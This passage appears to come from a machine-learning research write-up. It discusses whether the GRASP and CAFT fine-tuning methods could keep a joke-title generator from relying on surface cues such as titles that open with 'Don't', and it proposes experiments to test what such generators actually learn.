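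GRASP would be difficult to apply to jokes. The six stock patterns in the standard pun collection occur in only 22 per cent of its puns, so they are not a feature shared by every example. GRASP also works best when a cue and a task rarely occur together in pre-training, but joke formulas and jokes often do. In a dataset of only funny texts, the strongest shared feature might be the humour itself, and removing it would defeat the purpose of the training.

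CAFT seems more suitable when researchers already suspect a particular cue. They could look for a direction that represents openings such as "Don't", then fine-tune one title generator with that direction blocked and another without. If people found the first generator's titles as funny as the second's, and the titles took other forms, the first generator would have learned more than the opening. If its titles became serious, it might have depended on the opening, or the blocked direction might also have carried part of the humour. The researchers could also ask both generators for product descriptions or replies to letters. Jokes that suited those texts would suggest that the generators had learned something broader than how to write a funny title. "Don't" openings or a flippant tone would suggest that only a habit from the titles had carried over.
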